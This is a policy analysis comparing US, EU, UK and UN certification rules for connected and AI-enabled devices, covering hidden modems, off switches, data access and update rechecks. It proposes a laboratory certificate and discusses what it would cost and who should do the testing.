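Before the Texas company can sell its robot, a laboratory measures how strongly the radios transmit, which frequencies they use, and how much stray energy they leak onto others, but nobody examines the data the radios carry. A private certification body reviews the results and grants approval under an FCC ID. The applicant must also certify in writing that the robot is not on the Covered List, according to FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a draft order from July.

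The approval may not describe the robot itself. The same draft notes that some devices built around an approved radio module may be able to skip their own approval and rely on the module's FCC ID. An owner who looked up the number after "Contains FCC ID" would then find test reports for the module but no record of the whole device. The FCC was worried about makers of foreign routers using this shortcut, and it proposed requiring full certification for every device in the categories on the Covered List.

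Once the FCC has approved a design, identical units can stay on sale indefinitely unless the rules for that product change, according to *FCC Covered List*, an explainer from Element, a company that sells testing. The FCC is considering time limits on approvals. Minor changes to a product ordinarily need no filing. If an update made the robot upload sound as well as video, its radio emissions would stay the same, so the manufacturer wouldn't need a new radio test.

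One FCC rule does concern software. The FCC says Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and similar devices must have features that stop "unauthorized parties" from modifying their software. This keeps strangers from illegally retuning a radio. But in practice the manufacturer decides who is authorised, and often excludes the owner.

### A label that is not yet in use

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for the security of connected consumer products. Under the rules in eCFR's *Internet Transparency for Consumers* (2026), an accredited laboratory tests the product and a private label administrator decides whether it passes. A buyer can then scan a QR code to read the product's entry in a public registry.

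The programme excludes vehicles, medical devices and products meant mainly for businesses. That leaves out electric buses and probably police cameras and office robots, but a household version of the Texas robot could qualify. The rules treat the manufacturer's app and cloud service as part of the product if the owner needs them for more than basic operation. This is a good choice for AI devices because their models may run on a server.

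The registry entry has to explain how to change the password, how updates work and when security support ends. It also has to disclose whether the manufacturer keeps a bill of materials, but not include the bill itself. The manufacturer doesn't have to list the radios, name the servers the device contacts or explain how to turn off a modem. FCC staff could require much of this missing information without rewriting the programme, because the rules let them add any item they consider necessary.

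The label has been slow to arrive since the government announced it in July 2023. The first lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 while the FCC was reviewing the company's alleged ties to China. In April 2026, the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, 2026). The security controls and test methods are still undecided, according to the law firm Wiley (*FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*).

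The FCC is now asking how often manufacturers should renew the certification. A committee of stakeholders recommended every five years, while FCC staff prefer three, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a reposted news report. The FCC may also require more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products. Comments are due by 23 December. Three years is better than five, but a robot updated monthly would still go through about 36 versions between renewals. Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, reports that the FCC is also asking about monitoring products after they go on sale, which could catch some of those changes.

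### The European Union's security rules

The EU has the clearest rule on disclosing radios. Its Radio Equipment Directive requires the instructions for a device that transmits to list the frequency bands it uses and its maximum power in each. If the Texas company sold its robot in France, the manual would need an entry such as "832–862 MHz, 200 milliwatts". An engineer would understand from this that the robot has a mobile modem, but few buyers would.

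Since 1 August 2025, the same directive has also required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks. Many devices must protect personal data as well, and those that handle payments must guard against fraud. A three-part standard, EN 18031, turns these duties into detailed requirements. A manufacturer that follows it fully can usually assess its own product, but in some cases an independent body must do so, for example if the device lets users go without a password.

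EN 18031 requires the manufacturer to document the network interfaces the device exposes and to let an authorised user disable the optional ones. None of the other schemes comes closer to requiring an off switch. But the Texas company could classify the modem as essential, or argue that it exposes no network interface because it only makes outgoing connections.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, including wired products and software, but not cars. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The act's main requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027, and the EU intends them to replace the security rules for radio equipment.

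The act requires secure default settings, security updates for the product's expected life (normally at least five years), and limits on the data a product processes. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, but the user must be able to postpone them or opt out. Essential functions should remain available after an incident. This could encourage manufacturers to design devices that behave safely offline, but the act doesn't require a test with the modem off.

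A change triggers a new assessment under the act if it is a "substantial modification", meaning it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. Ordinary security fixes generally don't count. The act also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, so replacing a robot's model on a server could also be a substantial modification. The manufacturer usually makes that judgement itself. Security cameras and some other sensitive products need an independent assessment unless the manufacturer follows an approved standard.

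### A right to a copy of the data

The EU's Data Act does the most to show owners what their devices record. Since 12 September 2025, users of connected products have been able to request the data their products generate, free of charge and in the same quality that the manufacturer has. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make this data accessible by design, directly from the device where that is relevant and technically feasible. Before the sale, the seller must tell the buyer the type and estimated volume of data the product can generate, and whether it can store that data on a remote server.

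The act also gives these rights to someone who rents a product. A European city that rents street cameras could therefore have a claim to much of the data they collect, though privacy law would still protect the people in the pictures. A manufacturer may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user.

If the device used its own modem, an owner who receives this copy can't compare it with the traffic to check whether the manufacturer left something out. The act also doesn't give her a list of the servers the device contacts or a way to block them, and it exempts many small manufacturers.

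According to the preamble of the EU Data Act, the owner's right to a device's data covers raw and lightly processed data, but not information that complex proprietary algorithms infer from it. AI makes this limit more important, because a manufacturer could argue that a meeting transcript, or a list of the people a camera recognised, is inferred information. If the device sent only the transcript, the owner might have no right under the act to any of the data it sent. People whose words were in the transcript could still request their personal data under EU privacy law.

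### Britain's law and the UN vehicle rules

Britain's product security law has applied to connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. Its three main requirements are that manufacturers don't use a common default password, publish a way to report security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. The law is short and easy to enforce, with fines of up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue. But a robot that uploads video every night could meet all three requirements, because none of them limits what a device sends.

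UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers of vehicles, including buses, to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and UN Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. In the EU, both have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't take part in this approval system, and its Cyber Trust Mark excludes vehicles, so an American car buyer gets neither the UN approval nor the mark.

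Regulation 156 has the strongest rule on updates. The manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved, and seek a new or extended approval if it does. It must also tell the user what the update changes, and the vehicle must return to the old version or a safe state if installation fails. An update that only increased telemetry might not affect anything the authorities approved.

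Regulation 155 gives manufacturers a reason to keep the connection, because it requires them to monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and to be able to analyse vehicle data. The new Yutong bus that Ruter tested in Norway would probably have needed approval under both regulations. Yutong's access to the bus's power controls might not have prevented approval, as long as Yutong protected that access against outsiders.

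### The five answers

| Scheme | Must every radio be disclosed? | Can the owner switch it off? | Does it work safely offline? | Are destinations and content visible? | Does an update trigger a new check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio approval | Partly, through an FCC ID | Not required | Not tested | No | Only if it affects the radio |
| US Cyber Trust Mark (not yet in use) | Not in the registry | Not in the rules so far | Not in the rules so far | No | No, but the FCC proposes renewal every three years |
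| EU radio rules and EN 18031 | Yes, as frequency bands and power | Only optional interfaces | No specific test | No | Only if it affects compliance |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (mainly from December 2027) | Not explicitly | No, but she can opt out of automatic updates | Partly: essential functions should survive an incident | No | Only after a "substantial modification" |
| EU Data Act | No | No | No | A copy of much of the data, but no list of servers | No |
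| UK product security law | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | No | No | Partly: a failed update must leave the vehicle safe | No | Yes, if it affects approved features |

Most of these gaps exist because security schemes aim to keep out unauthorised people, and the manufacturer is authorised. A sealed modem that accepts commands only from the manufacturer can therefore pass easily, and may look safer than one the owner can reconfigure. This design is reasonable protection against criminals, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to check on the manufacturer.

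### What a list of parts would reveal

The FCC has proposed that every company applying for certification submit signed bills of materials for the product's hardware and software. The FCC compares them to the ingredients label on food. The bills would identify who made each component, where it was made, and what share of the component value came from each country. The manufacturer would have to report any change within 30 days.

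The FCC cites one drone maker as an example of why it needs this information. It alleges that Odyssey Robot falsely claimed to make its drones in the United States. The agency discovered the problem only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, which the rules didn't require, and the assembler denied doing the work.

The FCC estimates that a hardware list would cost up to $10,000 per product and a software list for an existing program under $5,000. It thinks about half of the equipment it reviews already meets the proposed requirements, and has asked companies for evidence on all three figures. American regulators already require software lists for connected medical devices. But according to a CISA notice described in TechInformed's *FCC supply chain plan could raise costs for device makers*, government policy doesn't generally require federal agencies to get such lists from software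 vendors.

A complete hardware list would show a cellular module even if the factory had left it switched off. This would prevent mismatches like those the Department of Energy found in two of about 30 inverters, if those arose because the documents listed only activated features. The list would also name the module's maker, which owners can't tell from the brand on the casing.

The owner would still not know whether the modem had power or a subscription, who could activate it, or where it sent data. A software list might name the language model inside a robot without describing how the model behaves. It might also omit a model that runs on the manufacturer's server. If the manufacturer updated the robot every two weeks, the list could be two versions out of date and still meet the 30-day deadline. A company that hid a modem could also omit it from the list, although the company's signature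 on the list would make the lie easier to punish.

The FCC is considering several cheaper versions. It could require lists only for drones, routers and other categories on the Covered List, or only from companies that present a heightened security concern. The second option would probably exempt the Texas robot. Owners would benefit more if every applicant had to list a device's radio modules and main chips, but not minor parts such as screws, and if owners could see the lists. The FCC asks whether the lists would help consumers, but its proposal would only require manufacturers to send them to the agency.

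### A certificate for AI devices

The certificate described next is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator offers it. It would fill the gaps in the table with five tests that a laboratory can run on a finished product.

The laboratory would begin with the manufacturer's declaration of every radio, including dormant ones. The declaration would list each radio's frequencies, purpose, SIM type and subscription holder, and everyone able to activate the radio. Engineers would then open several units from different batches and compare the boards with the declaration. Buyers need this check because equipment can contain radios they never agreed to. The modems on American port cranes, for example, were not part of any contract between the ports and the manufacturer. Public bodies also struggle to keep track of their equipment without such declarations. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026),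 a report from the congressional watchdog, found that only seven of 22 federal agencies had met all the government's requirements for inventories of networked devices.

To test offline behaviour, the laboratory would put the device in a shielded room with a small base station and interrupt the connection while the device was working. It would try three conditions: no signal, a signal but no response from the manufacturer's server, and a late response. Late responses are easy to overlook. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and Waymo's driverless cars sent a surge of requests for remote confirmation. Waymo said the backlog delayed some responses and contributed to congestion. The test should also reveal hidden dependencies, such as the one that stopped a Toyota's microphone from working when its owner removed the modem.

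For the traffic test, the manufacturer would have to supply a subscription that routes the modem's traffic through the laboratory's gateway, and a way for the laboratory to decrypt the messages, such as auditable encryption. For two weeks, engineers would use the device normally, leave it idle overnight, play recorded speech near it and switch its privacy settings on and off. They would compare every destination and type of data they found with a signed list from the manufacturer, and ask the mobile operator for a record of text messages, which bypass the gateway.

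This test would have shown General Motors' cars reporting their precise locations, but not GM selling the data afterwards, because the sales took place between companies. Only an investigation of the manufacturer's business could reveal them.

To prove that the owner's switch turns the modem off, the laboratory would measure the current to the modem and check that it falls to zero. Checking that the modem has stopped transmitting isn't enough, because some low-power modules can sleep for months. The laboratory would repeat the measurement after a restart, a factory reset and an update, since any of these might turn the modem back on.

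Eugene's cameras are the obvious case for this test, because the city ordered all 57 turned off and at least one stayed active. If a laboratory had tested a few of the cameras before Eugene signed the contract, the city would have learned that it couldn't control when they were on. The test couldn't have identified the particular camera that later stayed active.

The certificate would apply only to the software version that the laboratory tested, including any AI model that runs on a server. The manufacturer would need a new check before it added a destination or a type of data, activated a radio, replaced an AI model, or changed which remote commands could move the machine. It could release urgent security fixes immediately and have them checked afterwards. Amazon would have needed a new check when it switched certain Echo speakers from sending text to sending audio.

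A certificate for the household version of the Texas robot might contain the following entries. The findings are invented.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Radios | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and one LTE modem, all active; no others found in three opened units |
| Mobile subscription | The manufacturer holds it; the owner can't replace it |
| Off switch | None for the modem |
| Offline | Finishes the room and returns to its dock; spoken commands stop working |
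| Data sent | 900 megabytes of video a night to one server; hourly status reports to another |
| Valid for | Software version 4.2 and the speech model on the server in November 2026 |

The robot wouldn't need to pass every test to receive this document. A buyer might accept the nightly video in a warehouse but not in a bedroom, and a simple pass mark would hide that difference. A regulator could still set minimum standards for some products, such as requiring a safe stop for any heavy machine that moves among people.

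### How much would it cost?

Suppose the first round of tests takes 15 working days at $1,500 a day, or $22,500. Adding the FCC's upper estimates for the two lists of parts brings the total to $37,500. That is $3.75 per robot if the company sells 10,000, but $125 if it sells 300.

Rechecking could cost much more. If each recheck took four days and the manufacturer made four major updates a year for five years, the 20 rechecks would cost $120,000. Counting more updates as "major" would protect owners but would be expensive, and it might tempt manufacturers to postpone improvements. Laboratories could reduce the cost by automating the traffic test and testing once for all models that share a circuit board and software.

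Small manufacturers would find even the first test expensive. They could avoid most of it by leaving out the modem, because an owner can monitor a device that uses only her Wi-Fi. A regulator could reasonably require the full set of tests only for products with an independent connection.

### Which units should the laboratory test?

A manufacturer that chooses its own samples can send carefully prepared ones. This could happen under the Cyber Trust Mark, whose rules for later checks let the FCC and label administrators ask the manufacturer to submit products. It would be better for the laboratory to buy units anonymously from ordinary shops. For machines made to order, inspectors could pick a unit from a customer's delivery.

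Later checks also need to be frequent enough to worry a manufacturer. If a certifier retested a random 5 percent of its approved products each year, each product would have only a 23 percent chance of being retested within five years. Certifiers should do more frequent checks on products that move heavy machinery, record people or have a history of undeclared changes.

### When a certificate misleads

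Software can detect when a product is being tested and change how it behaves. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could reduce pollution during official emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A robot could similarly restrict its network traffic whenever it detected a laboratory's base station. To make such cheating harder, laboratories should also place some units in real homes and offices, with the occupants' consent, and compare their traffic with the test results.

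Buyers may also assume that a label covers more than it does. A shopper who sees the Cyber Trust Mark on a camera could easily think that the camera keeps her recordings private, when the programme covers resistance to attacks. People could also mistake the proposed certificate for proof that a manufacturer was honest. It should carry a prominent notice that the laboratory tested particular units and a particular version, and didn't examine what happened to the data after it reached the manufacturer.

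Liability gives manufacturers some reason to be accurate. The FCC declined to shield companies that use the Cyber Trust Mark from lawsuits, which Wiley's lawyers present as a risk for manufacturers to weigh before joining. That risk may well keep some away, but buyers have more reason to trust a company's statements if it can be sued for false ones.

### Who should do the testing?

Commercial laboratories have the equipment, but their income usually comes from the manufacturers whose products they test. The Cyber Trust Mark's rules require laboratories to have controls against conflicts of interest, and require an outside body to reassess the laboratories at least every two years. These safeguards are useful, but they don't remove the laboratories' financial dependence on manufacturers.

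An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Some factories chose and paid their auditor as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. The randomly assigned auditors gave far fewer false passes, and their factories reduced pollution. Product testing differs from factory audits, but manufacturers could pay into a similar fund, and the certifier could choose the laboratory.

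The FCC has concentrated on who owns the laboratories. It tightened its rules in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order it adopted on 30 April. According to the FCC's summary, the order also updates checks on products already on sale and creates confidential channels for people in the industry to report violations. Those channels could help expose hidden radios, because engineers at the factory know about a modem before any laboratory examines the device.

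Mobile operators would have to take part in the traffic test. Consumer groups could monitor products between official checks. Consumer Reports and Northeastern University have already tested 21 cars together, so the expertise exists outside government. Public buyers don't have to wait for a new law. A city choosing street cameras could require these five tests in its tender and refuse any camera whose modem it couldn't turn off.
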